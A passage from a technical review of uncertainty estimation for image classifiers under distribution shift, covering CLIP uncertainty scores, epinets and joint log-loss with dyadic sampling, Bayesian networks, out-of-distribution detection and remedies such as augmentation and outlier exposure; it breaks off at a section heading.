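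One answer is to base the evidence on the training data instead of the loss. Charpentier and colleagues' Posterior Network estimates how common an image's features were in training and assigns little evidence to rare ones. However, Postels and colleagues found that the method needed features with ten or fewer dimensions to train stably, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for a plain network. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC for detecting errors was also slightly lower (0.743 against 0.762).

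Defenders can also point out that a score may be useful even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two evidential networks were clearly the best at detecting their own mistakes on ImageNet, but they lost this advantage when all methods were required to have similar accuracy. The evidential networks had made more mistakes than the other networks, and extra mistakes on obviously difficult photographs are easy to detect.

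### Vision-language models

Training several copies of a model that learned from billions of captioned images is rarely practical. Researchers have therefore developed ways to score the uncertainty of vision-language models such as CLIP without changing the trained model. The largest probability from a plain CLIP classifier is already a simple uncertainty score, so a new method has to improve on it.

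*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) presents a score that flags CLIP's likely errors without changing its labels. For each class, the researchers fit a Gaussian distribution to CLIP's image features from ImageNet's training photographs. If CLIP labels a new photograph "husky", they check how typical its features are of huskies and average the result with CLIP's own probability. Judging by example images, they think the score mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

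On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method raised the AUROC for error detection from 0.807 to 0.875 with a small version of CLIP. With a more finely divided version of the model, they tested it on three shifted sets:

| Score | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's largest probability | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.761 |
| TrustVLM | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.643 |
| Full Gaussian for each class | 0.862 | 0.825 | 0.688 |
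| Simplified Gaussian for each class | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.703 |

TrustVLM, a related method, compares a photograph's features with the average features of its predicted class. All three added scores helped on ImageNet-V2, helped a little on corrupted photographs, and hurt on ImageNet-A. A likely reason for the harm is that ImageNet-A shows objects in unusual settings. If CLIP correctly recognises an alligator in a swimming pool, the photograph's features may be unlike those of the alligators in ImageNet, so the score flags a correct answer as unreliable.

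BayesVLM, which estimates uncertainty in the similarity between an image and each class name, had no advantage over the largest probability even without shift. In the same researchers' test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was 0.794, compared with 0.807 for the largest probability.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) try to measure epistemic uncertainty directly. Their method, REPVLM, trains a small network on a million image-caption pairs to estimate how common a set of CLIP features is, and treats rare features as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. This inference rests partly on an assumption that the researchers say nobody has proved for models like CLIP. The extra computation is about 6% of one pass through the model.

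They rejected the 90% of predictions with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. Besides ordinary photographs, they used artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and household objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet):

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 71.0% | 82.0% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
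| Length of the feature vector | 67.2% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Similarity to the average image | 70.4% | 78.8% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| REPVLM | 73.3% | 88.5% | 65.6% | 74.6% |

REPVLM did best on three of the four sets, but two much simpler scores beat it on sketches. When the researchers trained REPVLM on pairs from LAION, similarity to the average image also beat it on ObjectNet, with 78.4% against 72.8%.

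Ju and colleagues describe the correlation between REPVLM's uncertainty and prediction error as nearly perfect. They measure it as the rank correlation between the share of predictions rejected and the accuracy of the remainder. This equals 1 whenever accuracy rises at every step, even if the total rise is only from 70% to 71%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, 27% of the predictions to which REPVLM assigned the lowest uncertainty were wrong.

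Their main comparison leaves out CLIP's largest probability, which appears to be the stronger score for this purpose. Lin and colleagues used the largest probability to decide which predictions to accept from another CLIP model of the same design, and the accepted predictions were right 87% of the time, averaged over all levels of recall. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different data, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. A photograph of a husky can have typical features and still be easy to confuse with a malamute.

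## Whether better joint predictions count as robustness

Lu and colleagues found that epinets beat plain ResNets and ensembles by a wide margin on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, but only on joint log-loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the right combination of labels for a batch of images. Adding an epinet hardly changed accuracy or mCE. The lead on joint log-loss could matter to someone who will learn the labels of some unfamiliar photographs and use them in later decisions. It matters much less to someone who just wants the right label for each photograph, because most of the possible gain comes from predicting labels that the test has, in effect, already revealed.

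### Joint log-loss on ordinary photographs

The lead isn't specific to distribution shift, since epinets had already beaten an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Osband and colleagues also compared them there with four methods from *Uncertainty Baselines*. They tuned each method for joint log-loss, on condition that its marginal log-loss didn't get worse than the published figure. All four still did worse than the epinet:

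| Method | Joint log-loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|
| MIMO | no gain beyond what its better marginal predictions bring |
| MC dropout | better than a plain ResNet, but worse than an ensemble with a similar running cost |
| SNGP | worse than an ensemble of ten, even with an extra temperature |
| Heteroscedastic layer | close to an ensemble of 100 |

The heteroscedastic layer did surprisingly well for a method meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note that it is mathematically a kind of epinet.

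### Dyadic sampling

A batch of ten random photographs is a poor test of joint predictions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so about 96% of such batches contain no two photographs of the same class, and knowing one label hardly helps to predict the others. The joint log-loss is then close to the sum of the ten marginal log-losses. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) thought that joint scores added little to marginal ones in practice, and Wen and colleagues quote an objection of this kind from their paper, *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*.

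Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that the problem is severe even in simple tasks. They compared the best possible model with one that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 for every input. With five or more input dimensions, the second model's error was less than twice the best model's, even on batches of 10,000 inputs.

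Their remedy, dyadic sampling, repeats images so that some labels in a batch are related, because copies of an image share its label. It picks two images at random, then draws ten times from the pair, with both images equally likely each time. A batch might contain six copies of a husky photograph and four of a teapot photograph. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues divided the test photographs into pairs, drew a batch of ten from each pair and averaged the losses. Lu and colleagues also used dyadic batches of ten.

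A useless model could pass a test that repeats only one image. Suppose a bag holds many coins with different unknown biases, and a model treats them as all having the same bias. If the test tosses only one coin repeatedly, the model learns correctly from each toss and gets the best possible score. If the test tosses two coins, the model uses tosses of the first to predict the second, and its score drops.

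Osband and colleagues acknowledge that dyadic sampling is an imperfect substitute for very large random batches. A model that does very well under dyadic sampling could still do very badly on those batches.

### Ten labels for two images

Suppose a batch contains five copies each of two drawings, and a classifier gives "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each for both drawings. An ordinary classifier multiplies its marginal predictions, so the correct set of ten labels gets a probability of 0.5^10. Its joint log-loss is 10 × ln 2 = 6.93.

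A second model commits to one label per drawing for each value of its epistemic index. Half the values give "rabbit" for the first drawing and half give "duck". The same is true of the second drawing, independently of the first. All five copies of a drawing get the same label from any one version, so the model allows only four combinations, each with a probability of 0.25. Its joint log-loss is 2 × ln 2 = 1.39. A third model leans towards one label without fully committing:

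| Model | Probabilities within one version | Marginal log-loss per label | Joint log-loss of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 6.93 |
| Leaning | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 2.44 |
| Committed | 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 1.39 |

The three models have identical marginal predictions, so the gap of about 5.5 between the first and the last comes entirely from how they link the copies. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, point out that joint log-loss is the sum of the losses a model would have if it predicted each label in turn and updated on the earlier ones. The committed model's loss is 0.693 on the first copy of each drawing, the same as the ordinary classifier's, and zero on the other eight, because it has already updated on the first copy's label.

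The possible gap in joint log-loss grows as the marginal predictions get worse. If a model gives the true label of each image a probability of 0.9, the ordinary version has a joint log-loss of 1.05 and the committed version 0.21. If the probability is only 0.05, as it might be on ImageNet-A, the losses are 30.0 and 6.0. Two models can therefore differ greatly in joint log-loss while being equally bad at classifying individual images.

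The number of versions also matters. A committed model needs at least four versions to cover the four combinations in the example, and real photographs have many more plausible labels. Lu and colleagues' largest ensemble had 30 versions, while their epinets averaged over 1,000 values of the index. On ordinary photographs, Osband and colleagues found that the epinet's joint log-loss kept improving beyond 1,000 values. Part of the epinet's lead may come from having many versions that each take little compute.

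A temperature below 1 sharpens each version's predictions, which moves a model down the table. On ordinary photographs, this improved the epinet's joint log-loss more than its other scores. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, temperatures tuned on ordinary photographs hurt the epinet on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

### Decisions that depend on several labels

Joint predictions matter when the value of a decision depends on several outcomes together. Wen and colleagues give the example of recommending two films to a user who has one of two tastes, each equally likely. Of the four available films, two each suit a different taste, so each has a 50% chance of success. The other two are middling, with a 62% chance each. Choosing by marginal predictions alone would select the middling pair, but the user would then have a 13.5% chance of liking neither film. Recommending the two films that suit different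 tastes almost guarantees that the user will like one.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for some decisions, a model with the best possible marginal log-loss does no better than random guessing. In a small version of their example, a player guesses whether each of two people will call the rabbit-and-duck drawing a rabbit or a duck, and wins if exactly one guess is right. If everyone gives the same answer, guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other always wins. A model that treats the two answers as independent gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of winning, so it gives no reason to prefer the pairs that always win.

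A low enough joint log-loss rules out such failures. Suppose each possible action earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels in a batch, and someone takes the action that looks best according to the model. Wen and colleagues prove that, on average:

reward of the chosen action ≥ best achievable reward − √(2 × excess joint log-loss)

The excess is the model's joint log-loss minus that of exact Bayesian inference from the same training data. An excess of 0.02 means a shortfall of at most 0.2. An excess of 0.5 or more allows a shortfall of 1, the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee no longer limits the shortfall.

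### Whether the guarantee survives distribution shift

Wen and colleagues assume that all inputs come from one distribution. The inequality holds without this assumption, as long as the excess loss is measured on the same kind of images that the decisions are about. A low joint log-loss on clear photographs does not guarantee good decisions on foggy ones. Lu and colleagues met this condition for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C by measuring joint log-loss on the shifted photographs.

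A bigger problem is that nobody can directly check how large the excess is, because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for networks of this size. An epinet can beat an ensemble by a wide margin and still have a loss more than 0.5 above the ideal for a batch of ten labels. Wen and colleagues describe the excess as a conceptual tool for their analysis, since it can't be determined from real data alone.

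"Near-optimal" also means close to the best decision that the training data allow. If ImageNet's photographs contain too little information to recognise a swimming alligator, even that decision may usually be wrong. The guarantee can't apply to an image of a T. rex, because log-loss requires a true label and none of the classifier's labels is correct. Lu and colleagues report no joint log-loss for ImageNet-O.

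Many uses of a classifier involve only one label at a time. For example, the decision to accept a prediction or send the photograph to a person depends on the marginal prediction for that photograph, which the epinet improved little or not at all. Kirsch and colleagues argue that marginal log-loss is the right measure for a model that stays fixed after training, and joint log-loss for one that keeps learning from new labels. The ResNets and epinets in Lu and colleagues' study stayed fixed, so by this argument marginal log-loss is the right measure for them.

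### What repeated images reward

Dyadic sampling rewards consistency between copies of an image, whether or not that consistency reflects a lack of knowledge. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a fifth power of a probability is at least the fifth power of the average. So if an image appears five times, varying the prediction between versions of the model can't make the score worse, whatever the reason for the variation, provided that the marginal prediction stays the same and the variation is independent of the variation on the other image.

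A model could exploit this repetition without any new information about the images. For each value of the index, it could draw one label per image from an ordinary ResNet's probabilities, with the exact pixels determining the draw, so that identical copies would always get the same label. With enough index values, the marginal predictions would match the ResNet's, but the average joint log-loss would fall to about a fifth of the ResNet's. Osband and colleagues concede that someone could design a "cheating" agent that takes advantage of the repetition.

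In response, they developed augmented dyadic sampling, which randomly crops and sometimes flips each copy while keeping the original label. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, joint log-losses were higher than in the basic test, but the epinet still beat the ResNets and ensembles by a wide margin. Its lead therefore probably does not depend on the copies being identical.

The crops prevent the cheat just described, because different pixels lead to different random draws, but they wouldn't prevent one that uses a random function that changes gradually with a ResNet's features. Such a function gives similar outputs for two crops of the same husky, however well the ResNet has learned to classify huskies. The epinet's prior part includes a function like this, and augmented dyadic sampling doesn't test whether the variation left after training is concentrated on the kinds of images the model has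 learned less well.

Copying the labels also blurs the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The test gives every copy of an image the same stored label, as if everyone agreed on it, so a model that wrongly commits to one answer on an ambiguous drawing gets a better score. This may help explain the heteroscedastic layer's good result. Osband and colleagues argue that identical images in such benchmarks almost always have the same label, so the distortion may be small for most photographs.

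### Learning from a few new labels

Lu and colleagues value joint predictions under shift because these predictions indicate whether training on the unfamiliar images would remove the uncertainty. Someone who uses a classifier in fog could then choose which foggy photographs to label. This is useful only if a label for one photograph improves predictions for others, which is harder than recognising another copy of the same photograph.

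Kirsch and colleagues proposed testing this by updating a model without retraining it. The update gives more weight to the versions that predicted the new labels well. If one version gave a new label a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the first now counts nine times as much as the second. The researchers tried this on handwritten digits with MC dropout, using 10,000 versions and five new examples at a time:

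| How they chose the new examples | Change in accuracy after reweighting | Change in accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| To be informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |
| At random | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |

Reweighting did the most harm with the informative examples, which change the ideal predictions most. Kirsch and colleagues think the likely cause is the large number of weights, which makes even 10,000 random versions a crude approximation. They present the experiment as a first attempt, and it didn't include an epinet. Lu and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test for distribution shift, which would involve labeling a few foggy photographs, reweighting the epinet's index values and measuring accuracy on other foggy photographs.

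Active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label, offers another test of joint predictions. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing examples that would improve predictions on a set of target inputs, which could be foggy photographs. Kirsch and colleagues suggest allowing the model to choose the same example more than once. A model with poor joint predictions may keep choosing the same example because its predictions don't reflect how little a second label would add.

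There is some evidence that dyadic scores predict useful behaviour. Osband and colleagues tested seven methods on artificial data and on ten small real datasets, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the methods' joint scores in the two settings. Earlier, on low-dimensional artificial tasks, methods that ranked higher on joint predictions had also done better at sequential decisions. The real datasets didn't include ImageNet, and a correlation between two sets of joint scores doesn't show that either predicts accuracy under shift.

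Later studies have used the measure mainly for models that help choose their own data. Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to assess predictions of which answers people prefer, and *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) used dyadic batches of ten to compare uncertainty methods for choosing what to label. These models receive new labels, so joint log-loss suits them better than it suits a fixed image classifier.

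### Scoring epistemic uncertainty without copied labels

Collecting two independent labels for each image removes the problem of copied labels. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict both, and let it "cheat" by seeing the first label before it predicts the second. If seeing the first label changes the prediction, the model didn't know the true probabilities. For a label such as "rabbit", they calculate:

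epistemic variance = P(rabbit) × (P(rabbit second, given rabbit first) − P(rabbit))

For the ambiguous drawing, the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If everyone gives the same answer but the model can't predict which, the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1 and the model's estimate is 0.5.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs also gives calibrated estimates of how far its probabilities are from the true ones. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many people, their method gave better estimates than the existing methods tested. They warn that ensembles, epistemic neural networks and similar methods don't generally have this property, especially when the model fits the data poorly. But their result applies to new images from the same source as the training pairs, so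 it doesn't automatically extend to images with added fog.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses scoring rules such as log-loss to define what an epistemic score should predict. A model's expected log-loss on an image has two parts:

expected log-loss = loss of the best possible prediction + extra loss from the model's error

If people split evenly on whether a drawing shows a rabbit, and a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.9, the model's expected log-loss is 1.204. Predicting the true probabilities would still give a loss of 0.693, so the remaining 0.511 comes from the model's error. A good epistemic score should be high on images where the loss from the model's error is large.

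When a photograph has one clear label, the first part is zero and the second is the model's marginal log-loss. A researcher could therefore check whether an epinet's predictions vary most on the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C photographs where it gives the true label the least probability. This would test robustness more directly than dyadic sampling does, because the variation would have to identify likely mistakes before the model receives any labels.

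## Why uncertainty learned from training images misses shifted ones

An epinet's predictions can vary most on the photographs it is likely to misclassify only if its inputs differ between those photographs and the ones it classifies well. Training doesn't ensure this difference, because it uses only ordinary ImageNet photographs with correct labels. How much the predictions vary on a photograph of a dog in fog or a T. rex depends on which features the base network happened to learn and on the random functions in the epinet's prior network.

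### Features learned for known classes

Unlike SNGP, an ordinary ResNet isn't designed to keep the features of a T. rex apart from those of a triceratops. It could recognise a triceratops by its scaly skin and heavy body without learning anything about horns, and then give a T. rex almost the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse. If two photographs have identical features, the epinet's learnable part gives them identical outputs for every value of the epistemic index, and so does the random network that takes the features as input. Unfreezing the ResNet wouldn't necessarily help, because no training label depends on telling the two dinosaurs apart.

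Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show a clear case of feature collapse in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

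For larger networks, the researchers estimated how well the features can be used to distinguish known from unknown classes. They trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unknown ones. They call this classifier's error "irreducible", meaning that no feature-based method can avoid it. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknown-class images that resemble ImageNet's, this error was above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 network. The term is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

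Existing detectors did much worse than the linear classifier, so they also failed to use information in the features. Only a few directions in feature space distinguish a given set of unknown images, and differences in the other directions obscure the distinction. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and wildlife photographs, so choosing the right directions requires knowing which unknown images to expect.

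### What the random image networks could add

The epinet has one way to get around feature collapse. The 30 small convolutional networks in its prior take the image itself as input, so they can give different outputs for a T. rex and a triceratops even when the ResNet's features for the two are the same.

The difficulty is that they also give different outputs for two photographs of a triceratops. Suppose three photographs have identical features, and consider one random image network with its component z of the index. If its output on triceratops photographs averages 0.5z, the learnable part can cancel that average but not the differences between photographs:

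| Photograph | Random image network | Learnable part | Variation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triceratops, close up | 0.9z | −0.5z | 0.4z |
| Triceratops, far away | 0.1z | −0.5z | −0.4z |
| T. rex | 0.6z | −0.5z | 0.1z |

The T. rex has the least variation of the three. Random networks are not trained to recognize horns or jaws, so their outputs have no reason to be unusual on a new kind of animal. They might do better on heavy noise or fog, which changes pixels across the whole image. A researcher could test this by removing the image networks, retraining the epinet and comparing its confidence on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O.

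### Weights that training does not determine

Lu and colleagues explain the disappointing results differently. All their models started from what they call a relatively uninformed prior. A prior is the set of assumptions a model starts with before it has any data, such as the epinet's random networks or a probability distribution over a network's weights. They think a stronger prior is needed to account for the possibility of unfamiliar inputs.

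One way to examine this explanation is to keep an uninformed prior and do everything else as well as possible, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) did with Bayesian neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes close to exact Bayesian averaging but took hours on eight processors even for small networks.

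Better averaging didn't make Bayesian neural networks robust. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. On handwritten digits with added fog or extra brightness, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks performed much better when the digits were rotated, stretched or shifted.

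In the digit images, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A weight on a corner pixel is multiplied by zero in every training image, so it has no effect on the loss. Because the data provide no information about the weight, exact Bayesian inference leaves it with its prior distribution.

Suppose a unit in the first layer has 100 such weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rest of the digit contributes 2 to the unit's total. On a clean digit, the total is 2 whatever the 100 weights are. Fog then raises each border pixel to 0.5:

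total = 2 + 0.5 × (sum of 100 random weights)

standard deviation of the total = 0.5 × √100 = 5

The random part is now much larger than the part that depends on the digit. Averaging over many versions of the network doesn't remove the problem, because the unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative. Negative totals therefore can't offset high ones, so the average output rises from 2 to about 3.15, and the later layers receive values they never received in training.

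Ordinary training happens to avoid this because its penalty on large weights pushes any weight that doesn't help towards zero, so the unit's total stays at 2 in the fog. The same happens in every member of a deep ensemble, so the members stay accurate but don't disagree about the border pixels. This may be one reason why Abe and colleagues found that disagreement adds so little information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

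Constantly black pixels are an extreme case of a regularity in the training images that leaves some weights partly undetermined. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose that sum is 1. When both pixels are 1, they contribute 1 however the weight is divided between them. If noise changes the pixels to 1.2 and 0.8, the contribution becomes 1 + 0.2 × (first weight − second weight), and that difference is partly random. Noise breaks many such regularities at once. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian networks did worst on the four kinds of noise. Izmailov and colleagues extend the result to convolutional layers when all the small patches in the training images satisfy the same linear relation.

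### Whether a better prior would solve it

These results support part of Lu and colleagues' explanation. The failure came from the prior, and more accurate inference exposed it. When Izmailov and colleagues gave first-layer weights a low prior variance in directions where training images hardly vary, accuracy on shifted images improved. Replacing the usual normal prior with one that allows more extreme weights didn't solve the problem, so the prior has to reflect the structure of the images.

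But their prior works by making the network ignore unfamiliar changes. This is appropriate for fog, which leaves the label the same, but it doesn't help with a T. rex, where the unfamiliar part of the image should make the network uncertain. A prior that kept the network uncertain about every unfamiliar change would help with the T. rex but would also make the network uncertain about fog. A "stronger prior" can therefore mean one that removes variation or one that preserves it, and which is better depends on the shift.

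The epinet is less prone to this problem than a full Bayesian network. Its random adjustments change only the scores of an already trained ResNet, so they can't disrupt its internal features. For the same reason, a better prior for the epinet might lower confidence on a swimming alligator, but it wouldn't help the ResNet recognise the animal.

### Uncertainty that shrinks with more data

Weights that the data do determine cause a different problem. In the earlier example of a line with an unknown slope, one observation at x = 1 reduced the slope's variance from 1 to 0.5. After n observations there, the variance is 1 / (1 + n), and the uncertainty about the line at x = 100 is:

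standard deviation at x = 100 = 100 / √(1 + n)

The model's uncertainty at x = 100 falls steadily, from 10 after 99 observations to 1 after 9,999. It falls even though none of the observations are at x = 100, because the model assumes that the line continues.

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training photographs, a classifier's uncertainty about its weights disappears, but a T. rex is still an unknown class. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to a ResNet-18's features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's uncertainty shrank and it got worse at detecting images of other classes, until its detection performance was close to an ordinary layer's.

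The argument applies best to simple models on fixed features. It assumes that more data will determine all the weights, but the corner-pixel example shows that this can fail no matter how many digits one collects. More flexible models can also stay uncertain where they have no data, as Abe and colleagues' Gaussian process did. An epinet on a frozen ResNet is between these cases because it is nonlinear, but feature collapse can place an unknown object in a region of feature space full of training photographs.

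### What no detector can guarantee

A better model wouldn't remove every obstacle. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable in general from in-distribution data alone. A problem is learnable in this sense if an algorithm with enough training data gets close to the lowest possible error, whatever the unknown images are.

A detector trained only on known images can fail when unknown images look like them. Suppose a training set has a few photographs of plates with knives beside them. In one application, most pictures like this belong to an unknown class, table knives, and the detector should flag them. In another, they all belong to the known class, plates, and the detector should accept them. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the detector must treat these pictures the same way in both and will be wrong in one. It can learn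 which pictures to flag under extra assumptions about which unknown images can occur.

Li and colleagues object that detectors based on predicted probabilities measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, not whether the image is unfamiliar. A familiar ImageNet photograph can leave the network unsure if it shows several known objects. These detectors separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images poorly, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about a set of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. When set to accept 95% of known images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unknown ones, on average across 14 networks.

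A seemingly more direct approach is to model the images themselves and flag any that are improbable under the training distribution, but a model that fits the training images better can be worse at detecting unknown ones. Li and colleagues show this with an example that uses single numbers instead of images. Known values have a mean of 0 and unknown values a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known values flags −2 as unusual, although unknown values are hardly ever that low, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model centred far to the left of all the data fits the known values terribly, but it ranks higher values as less probable, which is the best possible rule here and gives an AUROC of 0.921. They found the same conflict in a ResNet-50's features, where making a Gaussian model fit the ImageNet training data less well improved its detection of unknown images.

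Li and colleagues largely accept the objection that users usually need to know whether a label is right, not whether the photograph comes from a new distribution. They recommend deciding first whether a model should handle a shift or report it, and they point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes that don't affect the label. Their criticism matters most for unknown classes, where none of the model's labels is correct.

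### Data augmentation

Every remedy adds information that the original training set lacks. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its photographs, and these copies show which changes should not affect the label. Lu and colleagues suggest using augmentation as a stronger prior for epinets, but they haven't tested this.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested several kinds on ImageNet-A, training a ResNet-50 each time:

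| Training method | What it does | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | makes the network less sensitive to tiny changes chosen to fool it | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | gives photographs the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
| AugMix | blends several altered copies of a photograph | 3.8% |
| Cutout | covers part of the photograph | 4.4% |
| Moment Exchange | swaps simple statistics of the features between photographs | 5.5% |
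| Mixup | blends two photographs and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | pastes part of one photograph onto another | 7.3% |

On ImageNet-A, the best method raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, less than replacing the ResNet's blocks with Res2Net's did. Style transfer greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions but did almost nothing on ImageNet-A. None of the methods helped much on ImageNet-O.

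Augmentation could even reduce an epinet's uncertainty on shifted images. Training on foggy photographs of dogs labeled "dog" teaches the learnable part to cancel the prior's variation in fog too. The lower uncertainty is appropriate if the classifier also becomes more accurate on such photographs. But augmentation doesn't train the epinet to be uncertain about objects outside the known classes, such as a T. rex, because each altered photograph still has a known label.

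### Outlier examples

Outlier exposure trains a network on examples of what it should be unsure about. Alongside the ordinary photographs, it uses a set of unrelated images and asks for equal probabilities on all labels:

loss = log-loss on known images + α × (log-loss against equal probabilities on outliers)

The number α sets how much the outliers count. With ten labels, a network that gives one label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has an outlier loss of 4.15. Spreading the probability evenly lowers the loss to its minimum of 2.30.

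Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier photographs. The outliers improved detection on most sets of unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which probably differ too much from the photographs. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes. Training the network to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar images made it worse at recognising familiar objects in them.

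Outlier exposure may also be difficult to use at full scale. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet-O tests because its developers hadn't got it to work on ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide, though it had worked with 64-pixel images.

Adding an extra label for "none of these" also depends on the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network was then good at assigning bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

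### Adaptation to unlabelled test photographs

Someone using a classifier in foggy weather usually has plenty of foggy photographs but no labels for them. Test-time adaptation uses these unlabeled photographs to adjust the network. A simple version updates the averages that many networks use to normalize their features.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photographs. If its value is 7 on a clear photograph of a dog, the standardised value is (7 − 5) / 2 = 1. Fog lowers the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 1, and the feature's value for the same dog falls to 4. Standardising this with the mean and standard deviation from clear photographs gives (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5, but using those from foggy photographs gives (4 − 3) / 1 = 1, the same as before the fog.

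Updating a classifier with a batch of new images works when the shift affects all the photographs in a similar way and the mix of classes stays about the same. If the new batch contains only dogs, the update removes part of what distinguishes dogs from everything else. The method is less suited to ImageNet-A, whose photographs are difficult for many different reasons.

Other versions train the network to make more confident predictions on the new photographs. This relies on the current predictions being mostly right. On ImageNet-A, where the ResNets in Lu and colleagues' study were wrong more than 90% of the time, it would mainly strengthen mistakes. It would also make the network more confident when it labels objects that belong to none of its classes, such as a T. rex.

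### Priors that depend on the new inputs

In the usual Bayesian model, an unlabelled photograph doesn't change the distribution over the weights at all. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change this by letting the prior depend on the new input. Their method, VIDS, favours weights that leave the prediction undecided. With two labels, a setting of the weights that gives one label a probability p on the new photograph has its prior plausibility multiplied by:

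p × (1 − p)

The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so the photograph multiplies the plausibility of the undecided setting relative to the confident one by 2.8. This has little effect if the training labels strongly support the confident setting, but it makes the model less certain if they provide little evidence about photographs of this kind.

VIDS also trains on many small random samples of the training data, because some will differ from the full set by chance and resemble a shift. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one is likely to resemble the shifted data. In the main version of the proof, they assume that the shifted data contain only kinds of input already present in training.

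In an artificial test with two labels, the training data left out the middle of the input range. VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best of the other three methods and 0.099 for SNGP. For the six experiments on photographs, the reported measure is accuracy, and VIDS had the highest in all six. Three of these experiments used CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were corrupted in the training set and 90% in the test set. The other three used photographs of faces and reversed the proportions of some attribute, such as grey hair, between the training and test sets.

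These tests are easier than ImageNet-C because the training data included the corruption. The proof also doesn't explain the results. The CIFAR-10 experiments drew ten samples of 20 test photographs at each of 25 training steps. If 10% of the photographs in a set are corrupted, a random sample of 20 would practically never contain 18 corrupted ones. The comparison also doesn't include a deep ensemble.

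VIDS would probably fail to flag a T. rex image as uncertain if the network gave it features similar to those of a triceratops. VIDS adjusts only the last layer of a network whose features are already learned, so many labelled triceratops photographs would support a confident prediction of "triceratops". Better features, such as those from large-scale pretraining, might help, but VIDS doesn't improve the features.

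### Ensembles trained for a range of shifts

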